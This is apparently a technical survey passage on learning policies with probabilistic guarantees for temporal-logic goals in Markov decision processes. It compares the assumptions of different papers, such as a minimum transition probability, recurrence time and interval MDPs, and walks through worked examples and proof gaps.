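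The algorithm alternates between simulating a batch of runs, in which it prefers actions with high upper bounds, and recomputing all bounds from the counts. Each recomputation could go wrong, so the algorithm splits the total risk δ among them, giving δ/2 to the first, δ/4 to the second, δ/8 to the third, and so on. It then divides each share equally among the possible transitions from the states it has found so far.

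The published proof has a gap here. It relies on the claim that a missed exit can happen only if one of the lower estimates is too high, so the budget already covers it. This is true only if p_min is larger than c times the number of next states. With p_min = 0.001 and the smallest number of samples that passes the test, c is about 0.022, so the claim fails. Palasamudram and colleagues close the gap by reserving a separate share of the risk for missed exits, which hardly changes the number of samples.

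The user may stop the algorithm at any time and get an interval that contains the optimal probability with probability at least 1 − δ, though the interval may be wide. Ashok and colleagues also prove that with enough simulation the interval becomes as narrow as the user wants, but only for a version of the algorithm with slightly larger margins. The number of runs in the proof is also far too large to carry out.

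### Why the first algorithm of this kind was impractical

In 2014, Tomáš Brázdil and others published a PAC algorithm that needs only p_min and the number of states. It is model-free and adapts delayed Q-learning, which collects a fixed number of samples of an action before changing the action's value. This number has to be very large to make every change safe.

Ashok and colleagues illustrate the difference with an action that leads to the goal or to a trap with probability 0.5 each. With δ = 0.1, the older algorithm needs more than a billion steps before its first update. Their algorithm can improve a bound after five samples. Even if four of the five end in the trap, the margin is 0.48, so the lower estimate for the trap is 0.32 and the upper bound on reaching the goal falls from 1 to 0.68, which is still correct because the true value is 0.5. After 500 samples, the interval is about 0.45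 to 0.55.

The older algorithm is impractical for larger models. Ashok and colleagues calculate that for a consensus protocol with 272 states, it would need about 10^338 steps before the first update. Even at one step per nanosecond, this would take far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 10^26 nanoseconds.

### Half an hour per model in 2019

Ashok and colleagues tested their algorithm on 16 cases, 11 of them MDPs and 5 from games, and gave each 30 minutes on one processor core. They ran it once with p_min alone and once with the number of possible next states of each action as well. Five of the MDPs show the range of results:

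| Model | States | True value | Interval with p_min only | Interval with the number of next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 0.548 to 0.556 | 0.5508 to 0.5514 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.108 | 0.069 to 0.240 | 0.104 to 0.113 |
| csma-2-2 | 1,038 | 0.5 | 0.379 to 0.664 | 0.4993 to 0.5005 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 1 | 0.133 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.497 to 0.503 |

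With p_min alone, the interval was narrower than 0.1 in 6 of the 16 cases and still ran from 0 to 1 in 5. With the number of next states, it was narrower than 0.1 in all 16 cases and narrower than 0.01 in 15.

Knowing the number of next states helps the learner in two ways. If it knows that an action has two possible outcomes and has seen both, it needs no further samples to rule out a third. It can also treat the leftover probability less cautiously, because the action must lead to one of the two known states. Whatever the exact probabilities are, the action's value is at least the smaller of the two states' lower bounds and at most the larger of their upper bounds.

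This explains the result for wlan-0, where the width fell from 0.87 to 0. If every possible outcome of an action has value 1, so does the action, and the learner doesn't need the probabilities. The width was 0 in eight cases, all with a true value of 1. These values can be determined from the transition graph alone, so they are not evidence that the method estimates intermediate probabilities well. The results for Pacman, consensus and csma-2-2 are better evidence of that.

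Even a small model can leave the learner with a wide interval. In a chain of 41 states without any choices, the learner knew the number of next states and still got an interval from 0.11 to 0.99, when the true value was 0.7.

### From reachability to LTL formulas

For an LTL formula, the learner also has to find the accepting end components of the product MDP. These depend only on the graph, so knowing p_min makes this possible too.

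*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) assumes a lower bound on the transition probabilities and a generative model. Its method samples every action in every state a number of times proportional to 1/p_min and takes the observed transitions as the graph. A standard graph algorithm then finds the accepting end components. In the two-room example, one observed slip excludes "fast" from the component.

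They then sample further to estimate the probabilities. In every model they consider plausible, each uncertain transition has a probability of at least p_min, so an estimation error can't remove a transition. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's probability of satisfying the goal is within a chosen tolerance of the optimum.

Their method also accounts for costs such as energy or time. Among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability, it looks for one with close to the lowest cost. The two aims can conflict inside an accepting end component. In their example, the lowest-cost behaviour alternates between two states at an average cost of 4 per step, but never visits the accepting state. Choosing among the permitted actions with equal probability satisfies the formula at an average cost of 5. They resolve the conflict by nearly always taking the low-cost actions and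 taking a random permitted action with a very small probability. The robot then visits the accepting state infinitely often with probability 1, at an average cost barely above 4.

Learning can succeed without a lower bound on the transition probabilities. The average-reward algorithm of Le and colleagues does not use p_min, and with probability 1 it returns only optimal policies after some finite time, though no one can verify when it has succeeded. Voloshin and colleagues write that without a lower bound "even infinite data is insufficient to verify an LTL formula", which is too strong if it means that learning must fail.

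The generative model is the more restrictive assumption. Suppose a corridor has ten doors in a row. Each opens with probability 0.1, and if it stays shut, the robot is sent back to the entrance. A generative model can place the robot directly at the tenth door. A robot that starts at the entrance gets through all ten doors on average once in 10 billion attempts, even though p_min is 0.1. Without a generative model, the number of attempts can grow like (1/p_min)^|S|, so the sample bound from p_min is finite but not polynomial, and therefore not efficient in the sense of Yang and colleagues.

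### Counting the losses during training

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use p_min without a generative model. They also ask how much the robot loses while it is still learning. If π_k is the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = Σ from k = 1 to K of (V_opt − V(π_k)).

Suppose V_opt is 0.9 and the robot uses "always fast", which has the value 0, in 30 of its first 1,000 episodes and an optimal policy in the others. Its regret is 30 × 0.9 = 27, or 0.027 per episode. Majumdar and colleagues call an algorithm regret-free if R(K)/K approaches 0 as K grows, even if R(K) grows without limit.

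The method first uses p_min to learn the graph. It then forms the product with a deterministic Rabin automaton, finds the maximal end components, and marks the accepting ones as goals and all others as forbidden. This leaves a reach-avoid problem, in which the robot has to reach a goal without first entering a forbidden state.

In each episode of this second stage, the algorithm forms an interval MDP, the set of all models compatible with the data at the chosen confidence level. It picks the model in which the goal is easiest to reach and follows the best policy for that model. The robot does well if this optimism is justified. Otherwise, it visits the states where the model is wrong and collects data that correct it.

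An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or the deadline passes. If the robot enters a forbidden state, it returns to the start and continues the same episode. The algorithm uses the optimistic model to set a deadline that the robot has only a small probability of missing, and it reduces this probability from episode to episode. Without a deadline, an episode could last forever under a policy that never reaches the goal.

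With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret stays below a bound whose largest term is

8|S| · √( 8|A| · K · α · log(2|A|Kα/δ) ),

where α is the longest deadline so far. Majumdar and colleagues prove that α grows at most logarithmically with K. Ignoring logarithms, the regret therefore grows like √K and the regret per episode falls like 1/√K.

The user can calculate this bound during training, which is an advantage over a guarantee of convergence in the limit. But the bound is loose. For a product with 8 states and 3 actions, δ = 0.05 and deadlines of at most 100 steps, it falls below 1 per episode only after about 300 million episodes. Until then it gives no information, because no policy can be more than 1 below the optimum. The deadlines may also be much longer than 100 steps. Their theoretical limit contains the term p_min^|S|, and for p_min = 0.001 and 8 states it is on the order of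 10^26 steps. The corridor with ten doors shows why such a term appears. Every learner has to get through the doors to see what lies behind them, so the number of episodes can't be polynomial in the number of doors, although Majumdar and colleagues call their graph-learning algorithm polynomial.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee that any particular policy is good. A policy picked at random from the first K episodes has an expected shortfall of R(K)/K, but the last policy may be bad. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that a regret-free algorithm may return non-optimal policies infinitely often. For example, it could use "always fast" in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million episodes, it would have used that policy only 1,000 times, and its average regret would be 0.0009 per episode.

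The step from LTL to reach-avoid contains an error. Majumdar and colleagues accept a maximal end component only if it contains none of the states that a Rabin pair allows the run to visit only finitely often. For example, a robot with the goal "FG a" may be able to walk freely between a room where a holds and a corridor where it doesn't. The room and the corridor then belong to the same maximal end component. The algorithm rejects the whole component because of the corridor and directs the robot to avoid both, although the robot could satisfy the formula with probability 1 by staying in the room. The reduction works if, for each Rabin pair, the algorithm deletes the states that may be visited only finitely often before it computes the maximal end components, as the standard procedure does.

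Majumdar and colleagues compared their algorithm with the PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues on reach-avoid tasks in a grid, and report that theirs converged in fewer episodes. Because these tasks specify the goal and forbidden states directly, the comparison is evidence for the reach-avoid learner but not for the reduction from general formulas.

### When nobody knows p_min

If the user has no lower bound, an algorithm can guess one and keep lowering it. Palasamudram and colleagues do this in stages. In stage k, their algorithm proceeds as if p_min were 1/2^k and sets the tolerance ε_k and the risk δ_k to the same value. It simulates runs, adds the results to its counts, collapses the end components and computes upper and lower bounds much as Ashok and colleagues do. Then it returns a policy and starts the next stage. During simulation it sometimes takes random actions so it never stops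 trying any part of the MDP.

They prove that with probability 1, every policy after some finite stage is optimal. The argument has three steps.

First, the guess eventually becomes a valid lower bound on p_min. If the true p_min is 0.001, this happens in stage 10, where the guess is 1/1,024. From that stage on, the PAC guarantee applies, so with enough runs the policy of stage k is within 1/2^k of the optimum with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

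Second, the algorithm returns only deterministic memoryless policies, and a finite MDP has finitely many of them. There is therefore a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, a returned policy within 1/2^k of the optimum must be optimal.

Third, the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, as in the algorithm of Le and colleagues. For example, if both earlier conditions hold from stage 10 on, the probability that at least one of those stages returns a non-optimal policy is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + ... = 1/512.

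Palasamudram and colleagues consider this stronger than the result of Le and colleagues. They describe the earlier result as convergence in value only, although its proof also covers the policies. The new feature of the staged algorithm is that its decisive stage depends on two properties of the MDP, p_min and the gap, instead of on discount factors.

The user knows neither of them. Palasamudram and colleagues give a lower bound on the gap for rational transition probabilities:

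(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

Each action's transition probabilities have a least common denominator, and D is the largest of these. Suppose a hallway has two doors. One leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and to a trap with probability 0.1, and the other does the reverse. With 3 states, 2 actions and D = 10, the bound guarantees that the tolerance is small enough from stage 58 on. The true gap is 0.8, and the decisive stage is actually stage 4, when the guess first falls below 0.1. Someone who knows D can calculate a safe stage, but D already gives a lower bound on p_min, because no non-zero probability can be smaller than 1/D.

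A narrow interval doesn't show that the decisive stage has passed either. In stage 3 the guess is 1/8, and with a risk of 0.01 per transition, the algorithm rules out any outcome it hasn't seen in 35 samples. A robot that slips with probability 0.001 makes 35 fast moves without a slip 97% of the time. The algorithm would then treat "fast" as perfectly safe, and any bounds that depend on this could be narrow and wrong.

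The proof also requires too many runs to be practical. If the best policy needs 10 steps to come close to its full value, the proof requires about 10^31 samples of each action in stage 4. For their experiments, Palasamudram and colleagues used a much smaller number of runs, which grows with k² and with the number of states found. They also ended a run when no new state had appeared for a long time, instead of testing whether the robot was stuck. Because of these two changes, the theorems don't cover their experiments.

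They tested this practical version on nine benchmark models, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The policies settled after a median of 2 stages, and in every model their probability of satisfying the goal was close to optimal. The smallest model, with 7 states, took 55 samples, and a network protocol with 1,038 states took 569 million. In a model with 27,766 states, the learner found an optimal policy after seeing only 4 percent of the states.

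Most of these models are not demanding tests. The optimal probability is 1 in six of the nine models. In another it is 0.00 to two decimal places, so almost any policy is near-optimal in that model. Pacman, with an optimal probability of 0.55, took 7 stages. The guess in stage 2 is 1/4, so if a model has a transition probability below 1/4, the theorem doesn't account for its policy already being optimal at that stage.

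In the dining philosophers model, in which several processes compete for shared resources, the policy was optimal from stage 2 on, but the gap between the upper and lower bounds began to narrow only around stage 16. The researchers could tell that the policy was already optimal because they knew the true optimum. A user who relied on the bounds would have trained for many more stages before having any reason to trust the policy.

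### Where a lower bound can come from

In some systems the designer knows p_min because people built the randomness in. If a communication protocol makes its random choices by tossing fair coins, one toss at a time, every transition has probability at least 0.5. Ashok and colleagues point out that for models written in the PRISM language, one can find the bound in the program text without constructing the state space. This is useful when a model is too large for exact computation but easy to simulate. They also mention chemical reaction systems, where bounds on the reaction rates are typically known.

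The bound is harder to justify for a physical robot, because test data alone cannot provide it, however many moves pass without a slip. The designer needs a reason to rule out very rare slips, such as knowledge of how the wheels and the floor can fail. Even then, it would be strange to know that no failure is rarer than one in a thousand. Engineers usually try to show that failures are rare, which puts an upper bound on their probability, while p_min is a lower bound.

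The value of p_min also depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If a robot slips with probability 0.1 and is then equally likely to land in any of 100 cells, each of these transitions has probability 0.001. A finer grid for the same robot makes p_min smaller and the learning problem harder.

Setting p_min below the true smallest transition probability keeps the guarantee valid but requires more samples, while setting it above makes the guarantee false without any warning. Suppose the user claims p_min = 0.01 in the two-room example, but the robot slips with probability 0.001. After 299 fast moves without a slip, the learner concludes with supposed 95 percent confidence that "fast" never slips. But 299 moves pass without a slip with probability 0.74, so the learner makes this error in 74 percent of cases, not the at most 5 percent that the user expects. If the learner then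 chooses "always fast", the user expects a satisfaction probability of 0.9, but the true probability is 0.

A later slip would expose the mistake if the learner is still sampling and revises its graph. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues looks for end components again after every batch of runs, so it can recover. Voloshin and colleagues compute the end components once, at the start, and make all later plans within them.

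## Guarantees from a bound on how soon behaviour settles

A user who cannot justify a value for p_min may still know how soon a robot's behaviour settles into a lasting pattern. In the two-room example with slip probability p = 0.001, a robot that always chooses "fast" falls into the trap within 3,000 steps in 95 percent of runs. A user who knows that behaviour settles within 3,000 steps can watch a run for that long and treat the robot's behaviour at the end as permanent.

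Some definitions of this settling time cover every policy and others cover only the best one. The choice of definition affects whether the user must also know the transition graph.

### What Fu and Topcu assume and prove

The PAC algorithm in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) takes as input the states, actions and labels, a Rabin automaton, ε, δ and a number of steps T. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for every transition probability. Perez and colleagues list the algorithm as needing the graph, but the graph is not among its inputs.

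T is an upper bound on what Fu and Topcu call the state value mixing time. Let C be the set of states in accepting end components of the product MDP. The mixing time is the smallest t such that, from every state, an optimal policy's probability of reaching C within t steps is within ε of its probability of ever reaching C.

The algorithm follows R-MAX, a general RL method that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2003. A state counts as known once the learner has estimated all its transition probabilities to within ε/(NT), where N is the number of states in the MDP. The learner merges all unknown states into one and treats it as accepting. It then follows the policy most likely to reach an accepting state within T steps. This policy either does well in the real environment or soon leads the robot into an unknown state, where the learner collects data. If the robot seems stuck,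 the learner may restart it in a random state, though not every environment permits this. Training ends when all states are known.

The returned policy is within 3ε of the optimum. An action has at most N possible next states, so the estimation errors add up to at most ε/T per step and ε over T steps. The best T-step policy in the learned model is therefore within 2ε of the best T-step policy in the real MDP, and stopping the count at step T adds at most another ε to the error. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. It doesn't depend directly on the size of the automaton, because all automaton states share data about the environment.

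The theorem compares the returned policy's probability of reaching C within T steps with the optimal policy's probability of ever reaching it. Further steps cannot lower the returned policy's probability of reaching C, so the guarantee also holds over an infinite horizon.

The proof, however, assumes that the learned model has the same graph as the real MDP. Fu and Topcu argue that the learner must have identified the graph once all states are known. But accurate estimates don't ensure this, since a transition with probability below ε/(NT) may be missing from the data.

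The two buildings from the discussion of rewards provide a counterexample. The first offers a satisfaction probability of 0.9. The second is safe to enter but allows only "fast", so it offers 0. The best policy reaches the first building's accepting end component in one step if at all, so T = 1 is a valid bound for every p. The required number of samples therefore doesn't depend on p, and if p is small enough, the data most likely contain no slip. The learned model then gives the second building a satisfaction probability of 1, and the robot goes there.

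The theorem holds if the user knows both T and the graph. Later papers are right that the proof needs the graph, but describing the method as needing only the graph leaves out T.

Fu and Topcu tested the algorithm on an MDP with eight states, using T = 15 and δ = 0.05. It needed 55,321 steps for a total error of 0.05 and 274,968 for 0.01, although the policy was already optimal after 204,468. They also tested a robot in a 10 × 10 grid with four kinds of terrain. With T = 50, learning took 155,089 steps and about 27 minutes. The program spent most of that time finding end components. Fu and Topcu could choose T because they had built both models. They suggest that a user without a bound could start with T = 1 and keep increasing it, but the user wouldn't know when T was large enough.

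### Recurrence time

Perez and colleagues define a settling time, called the recurrence time, that makes knowledge of the graph unnecessary. Under a fixed policy, a set of states is closed if the robot cannot leave it and can get from any state in it to any other. With probability 1, a run ends up in a closed set and visits all its states infinitely often. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps from the start visits every state of some closed set at least twice. The MDP's ε-recurrence time is the largest such value among all deterministic memoryless policies.

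In the two-room example, the slowest policy to settle uses "fast" in one room and "slow" in the other. It makes one fast move every three steps on average, so with p = 0.001 it slips about once in 3,000 steps. Its recurrence time for ε = 0.05 is about 8,700 steps, rising to about 8.7 million for p = 0.000001. If "fast" never slips, the robot settles within a few dozen steps under any policy. A user who knows that T is at most 8,700 therefore knows that p is either 0 or at least about 0.001, which is the relevant part of the information that p_min would provide.

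Knowing T makes it simple to estimate the satisfaction probability of a single fixed policy. Perez and colleagues describe a test that samples runs of T steps and counts those that end in an accepting closed set, using the transitions seen in each run to judge whether it did. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a sample of 1,060 runs is enough to estimate the probability to within 2ε = 0.1.

### The ω-PAC algorithm

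To find a good policy, Perez and colleagues use an algorithm they call ω-PAC. It works on the product MDP and only needs to reset the robot to the start state:

1. The learner treats every state-action pair with fewer than k samples as unknown. In its model, such a pair leads to an imaginary state where the formula is certain to hold.
2. It computes an optimal policy for this model and follows it for T steps from the start.
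3. It updates its counts and repeats the first two steps until the policy can no longer meet an unknown pair within T steps. Then it returns the policy.

Because the model is optimistic about unknown pairs, the robot has a reason to try them. The threshold is

k = |S|²T² · ln(2|S||A|/δ) / (2ε²),

rounded up. Hoeffding's inequality then ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all estimates for known pairs are within ε/(|S|T) of the true probabilities.

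The returned policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the optimum. In the real MDP, at most a fraction ε of runs have not settled within T steps. The estimation errors change the probability of settling in a given way within T steps by at most ε, so at most a fraction 2ε of runs in the learned model have not settled. A policy's satisfaction probability therefore differs between the two models by at most ε + 2ε = 3ε. The learner may underestimate the best policy by up to 3ε and overestimate the policy it chooses by up to 3ε, which gives the total of 6ε.

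The learner doesn't need to know the graph because T covers bad policies too. Suppose a slip is possible but missing from the learned model. If the estimates meet their accuracy guarantee, the slip's true probability is at most ε/(|S|T), so a robot that always chooses "fast" slips within T steps with probability at most ε/|S|. But T is long enough for nearly all of this robot's runs to have ended in the trap, so the learner cannot have overlooked a possible slip. This argument doesn't work with Fu and Topcu's mixing time, which covers only an optimal policy.

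### A grid with 12 product states

Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid where a robot has to visit two cells again and again and avoid a trap. Each action names two directions, such as north and east. The robot moves in each of them with probability 0.4 and stays where it is with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and the recurrence time is 19 for ε = 1/20. With δ = 1/10, the threshold is

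k = 12² · 19² · ln(960) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 71 million.

For all 48 state-action pairs, this is up to 3.4 billion samples. The program finished in about 40 minutes, and the researchers saw no run return a non-optimal policy.

The theorem guarantees much less than this result. Since 6ε = 0.3, it only ensures that the policy is within 0.3 of the optimum with probability 0.9. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, the user would have to set ε = 1/120. That would multiply k by 36, to about 2.6 billion, if T stayed at 19. The smaller ε could also increase T, but not reduce it.

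A second theorem bounds the losses during training. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps at which the current policy is more than 9ε below the optimum is at most of the order

|S|³|A|T³/ε⁴,

ignoring logarithms. This is polynomial, as efficiency requires, but the exact bound for the grid is about 13 trillion steps. In another experiment, on a chain of states, Perez and colleagues varied k and found that a small value is typically enough. They conclude that the bounds could be tightened.

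The number of samples required rises steeply when settling takes longer. For the two-room example with p = 0.001, T = 8,700 and the same ε and δ, the formula gives about 6 trillion samples per state-action pair. A learner given p_min = 0.001 needs only a few thousand fast moves to discover the slip. The difference arises because k grows with T², and T grows like 1/p.

### Deriving T from p_min

A user who knows p_min can calculate an upper bound on the recurrence time. In the worst case that Perez and colleagues consider, the robot has to visit every state along a path of |S| transitions, each with probability p_min. It succeeds with probability p_min^|S| per attempt, and it must succeed twice. This gives

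T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

The smallest transition probability in the grid is 0.2. With 12 states and ε = 1/20, the bound on the recurrence time is about 2 × 10^10 steps, while the true value is 19. With this bound in the formula for k, the learner would need about 10^26 samples of each pair instead of 71 million. A user who knows only p_min should therefore choose an algorithm that uses it directly.

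### Expected conditional distance

If the goal is only to reach some state, it is enough to know how long successful runs take. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, call this the expected conditional distance (ECD). A policy's ECD is its expected number of steps to the goal, counting runs that never reach it as 0. The MDP's ECD is the lowest ECD of any optimal policy. For crossing the hallway, it is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9. The older stochastic shortest path measure is infinite here because it counts a failed run as infinitely long.

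*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the ECD to two-player games, but averages over successful runs only, which gives 1 for the hallway. If a robot succeeds in one run out of ten and takes 1,000 steps when it does, its ECD is 100 by the original definition and 1,000 by this one.

The ECD can be much smaller than the recurrence time because bad policies don't affect it. Suppose the robot in the hallway can also push at the jammed door, and each push takes it to the goal with probability 0.0000001 and to the trap with the same probability. A robot that always pushes needs about 15 million steps to settle with probability 0.95, so the recurrence time is at least that long. The ECD is still 0.9, because the best policy is to cross.

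Knowing the ECD lets us replace "F goal" with a goal that has a deadline. If the expected number of steps is at most ℓ, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of the robot needing more than ℓ/ε steps to reach the goal is at most ε. For ℓ = 50 and ε = 0.05, a deadline of 1,000 steps lowers the success probability by at most 0.05. Asadi and colleagues run a learning algorithm for finite horizons with the deadline 2(ℓ + 1)/ε, here 2,040 steps, and tolerance ε/2. The resulting policy is within ε of the optimum for the original goal.

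Svoboda and colleagues use a different algorithm for MDPs. It explores a state only if some policy can reach it within 6ℓ/ε steps with probability at least ε/(7|S|). Ignoring logarithms, the expected number of samples is of the order

|S|⁶|A|ℓ³/ε⁶.

For 12 states, 4 actions, ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.05, this is nearly 10^18, ignoring constant factors. Experiments are left to future work.

They also prove that a learner needs a number of steps at least proportional to the ECD. In their example, a robot travels for about ℓ steps on average before it can try two buttons, one leading to the goal and the other to a trap. Until then, the learner can only guess which is which. They add that this holds even if the learner knows the graph, but their graph doesn't show which action belongs to which arrow. As in the hallway with two buttons, if the arrows were labelled, the learner would know which button to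 press unless each button could lead to either place.

The ECD doesn't help the learner find accepting end components. In the two-room example, the ECD for reaching the rooms is 0.9 however small the slip probability is. For a goal like "GF a and GF b", the user therefore needs to know something more, such as the graph.

### Recurrence under a constraint

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) determines how much further knowledge is necessary when the learner has a generative model. The task is for a robot to visit one set of states infinitely often with the highest possible probability, while visiting a second set infinitely often with probability at least q. For example, the robot may have to keep servicing several locations and keep returning to its charger.

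Such a constraint can require randomness that memoryless policies can't provide. Suppose a robot can wait in a hallway or leave, and leaving takes it to the goal or the trap with probability 0.5 each. It must stay out of the trap with probability at least 0.9, so the best solution is to leave with total probability 0.2. But a memoryless policy that leaves with any positive probability per step will eventually leave with probability 1. The robot must instead choose once at the start, waiting forever with probability 0.8 and leaving with probability 0.2. Wagner and colleagues prove that a random choice between two memoryless policies is always enough if those policies may themselves choose actions at random.

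Their algorithm uses the samples to find the maximal end components, collapses them, and solves the remaining reachability problem as an average-reward problem. Ignoring logarithms, the number of samples per state-action pair is of the order

1/p_int + B/ε².

B bounds the transient time, which is the longest expected time that any deterministic memoryless policy takes to enter a closed set, from any state. The other quantity, p_int, is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities inside maximal end components. The slip in the two-room example leads out of the component, so it doesn't affect p_int, which is 0.5, but it does affect B, which is about 3,000 for p = 0.001. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 1.2 million samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, compared with the 6 trillion for ω-PAC. Part of the advantage comes from the generative model.

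Wagner and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, and show why B alone is not enough. In their example, a robot chooses between two options. The first lets it visit a target forever with probability 0.5. The second takes it to a place where each attempt to reach the target succeeds with probability β, and the robot returns there after each visit to the target. The second option satisfies the goal with probability 1 if β is above 0, and never satisfies it if β = 0. Every policy enters a closed set within two steps for any β, so B gives no information about β. The recurrence time depends on β because the robot must also visit every state of the closed set twice, which takes longer as β falls.

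If the user knows neither B nor p_int, the algorithm can run repeatedly with increasing N, taking N samples per pair, guessing B = N^(1/4) and setting ε = N^(−1/4). The policies then approach the optimum with probability 1. If the true B is 3,000, the guess becomes valid only when N reaches about 80 trillion.

### Which of these quantities can an engineer know?

The two-room example shows which quantities respond to a rare slip. The values for the first two rows assume ε = 0.05.

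| Quantity | Policies it covers | p = 0.001 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixing time of Fu and Topcu | an optimal policy | 1 | 1 |
| recurrence time of Perez and colleagues | all deterministic memoryless policies | 8,700 | 8.7 million |
| ECD for reaching the rooms | the fastest optimal policy | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| transient time of Wagner and colleagues | all deterministic memoryless policies | 3,000 | 3 million |

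The mixing time and the ECD are easier to estimate because they concern only good behaviour. An engineer often knows roughly how long a successful delivery takes. If the battery lasts 10,000 steps and the robot cannot recharge, no successful run takes longer, so 10,000 is a safe bound on the ECD. But the battery then gives "F goal" a deadline, and the user could have used a finite-horizon algorithm directly. Without such a limit, the engineer has to guess how long the best policy takes without knowing what that policy is. Asadi and colleagues give a general bound of (1/p_min)^|S|, which is about 244 million steps for 12 states and p_min = 0.2, and leave better estimates for particular models to future work.

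To bound the recurrence time or the transient time, the engineer has to claim that under every policy, even a bad one, any permanent failure that can happen will happen soon. As with p_min, this claim is hard to justify for a physical robot and easier to justify for a communication protocol or a game in which every round ends after a few steps. Palasamudram and colleagues consider all these parameters typically unknown.

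The learner also cannot measure the recurrence time, because of the ambiguity that Yang and colleagues used in their impossibility proof. A hallway whose buttons never work most likely produces the same data as one whose buttons work very rarely, but the second has a far longer recurrence time.

### When the supplied bound is too small

Overestimating T keeps the guarantee valid and costs samples, since k grows with T². An underestimate has different consequences for different algorithms.

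If T is too small, ω-PAC can return a worthless policy. Suppose a corridor leads to a trap after 50 steps, while a door beside the start leads to the goal with probability 0.9. If the user supplies T = 20, the learner never reaches the end of the corridor, and its model assigns the unexplored part a success probability of 1. The policy that walks down the corridor uses only known state-action pairs in its first 20 steps, so the algorithm stops and returns it, even though its true satisfaction probability is 0.

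In other cases, a large k protects the user against supplying too small a T. In the two-room example with p = 10^−6, supplying T = 100 instead of 8.7 million still gives a k of about 790 million, so the learner observes "fast" slipping about 790 times. But with p = 10^−10 and the same k, it would observe no slip with probability 0.92 and might return "always fast".

Underestimating the ECD weakens the guarantee but does not make it false. Svoboda and colleagues compare the returned policy with the best policy whose ECD is at most the supplied ℓ, so the user can choose any ℓ, depending on how long success may take. Suppose a short route takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.6, and a long one takes 1,000 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. For ℓ = 50, the best permitted policy takes the long route in only a few percent of runs and succeeds with probability 0.61. The returned policy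 is then within ε of 0.61, although 0.9 was possible.

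## Planning with estimated probabilities: intervals and priors

A designer often has the data already, perhaps from a week of test runs, and wants to know what they imply for the policy in hand. The useful answer is a lower bound v on the policy's satisfaction probability, with

Pr(V(π) ≥ v) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability is over the data. This bound doesn't show how close the policy is to the optimum. It also doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, because v may be 0, which is always correct and tells the designer nothing.

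Wolff, Topcu and Murray (2012), in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave a method for computing such bounds. They assume the transition probabilities lie in a given set, combine the MDP with an automaton for the formula, and look for the policy that maximizes the worst-case probability of satisfying the formula over that set. Later researchers build the set from data.

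### From counts to an interval MDP

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual way to construct the intervals. For each state, action and next state, the designer counts how often the transition occurred and computes an interval that contains its true probability with confidence 1 − γ. If the robot in the two-room example succeeds in 450 of 500 attempts to enter room a, Hoeffding's inequality with γ = 0.05 gives a lower end of about 0.84. The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) starts at about 0.87. It is narrower because it uses the exact binomial distribution, in which frequencies near 0 or 1 fluctuate less than frequencies near 0.5. For an action the robot has never tried, every interval runs from 0 to 1.

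The interval MDP is the set of all MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within these intervals. It contains the true MDP only if all intervals are correct at once, so the designer divides the total risk δ among them:

γ = δ / (|S| · |A| · |S|).

With 4 states and 3 actions, there are 48 conceivable transitions. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among them gives each a risk of about 0.001, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the entry probability falls from 0.87 to about 0.85.

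If the true MDP is in the set, a policy's worst-case value over the set is at most its true value. This holds for all policies at once, so the designer can use the same data to choose the policy and to compute its guarantee.

### The robust Bellman update

For a reachability goal, the worst-case values satisfy a modified Bellman equation:

x(s) = max over actions a of min over P of Σ_s' P(s') · x(s').

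Here P ranges over all probability distributions that respect the intervals for s and a. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain how to find the minimum by sorting the possible next states by value:

1. Give every next state the lower end of its interval. The probability still missing from 1 is the budget.
2. Starting with the next state of lowest value, raise each probability to its upper end until the budget runs out.

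Suppose an action can lead to a trap, a corridor or the goal:

| Next state | Value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trap | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| corridor | 0.5 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| goal | 1 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The lower ends add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 of the probability to assign. In the worst case, 0.15 of it goes to the trap and the remaining 0.20 to the corridor, so the action's value is 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.65. Sorting in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.875. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues uses only the lower ends and counts the whole 0.35 as failure, which would give 0.55.

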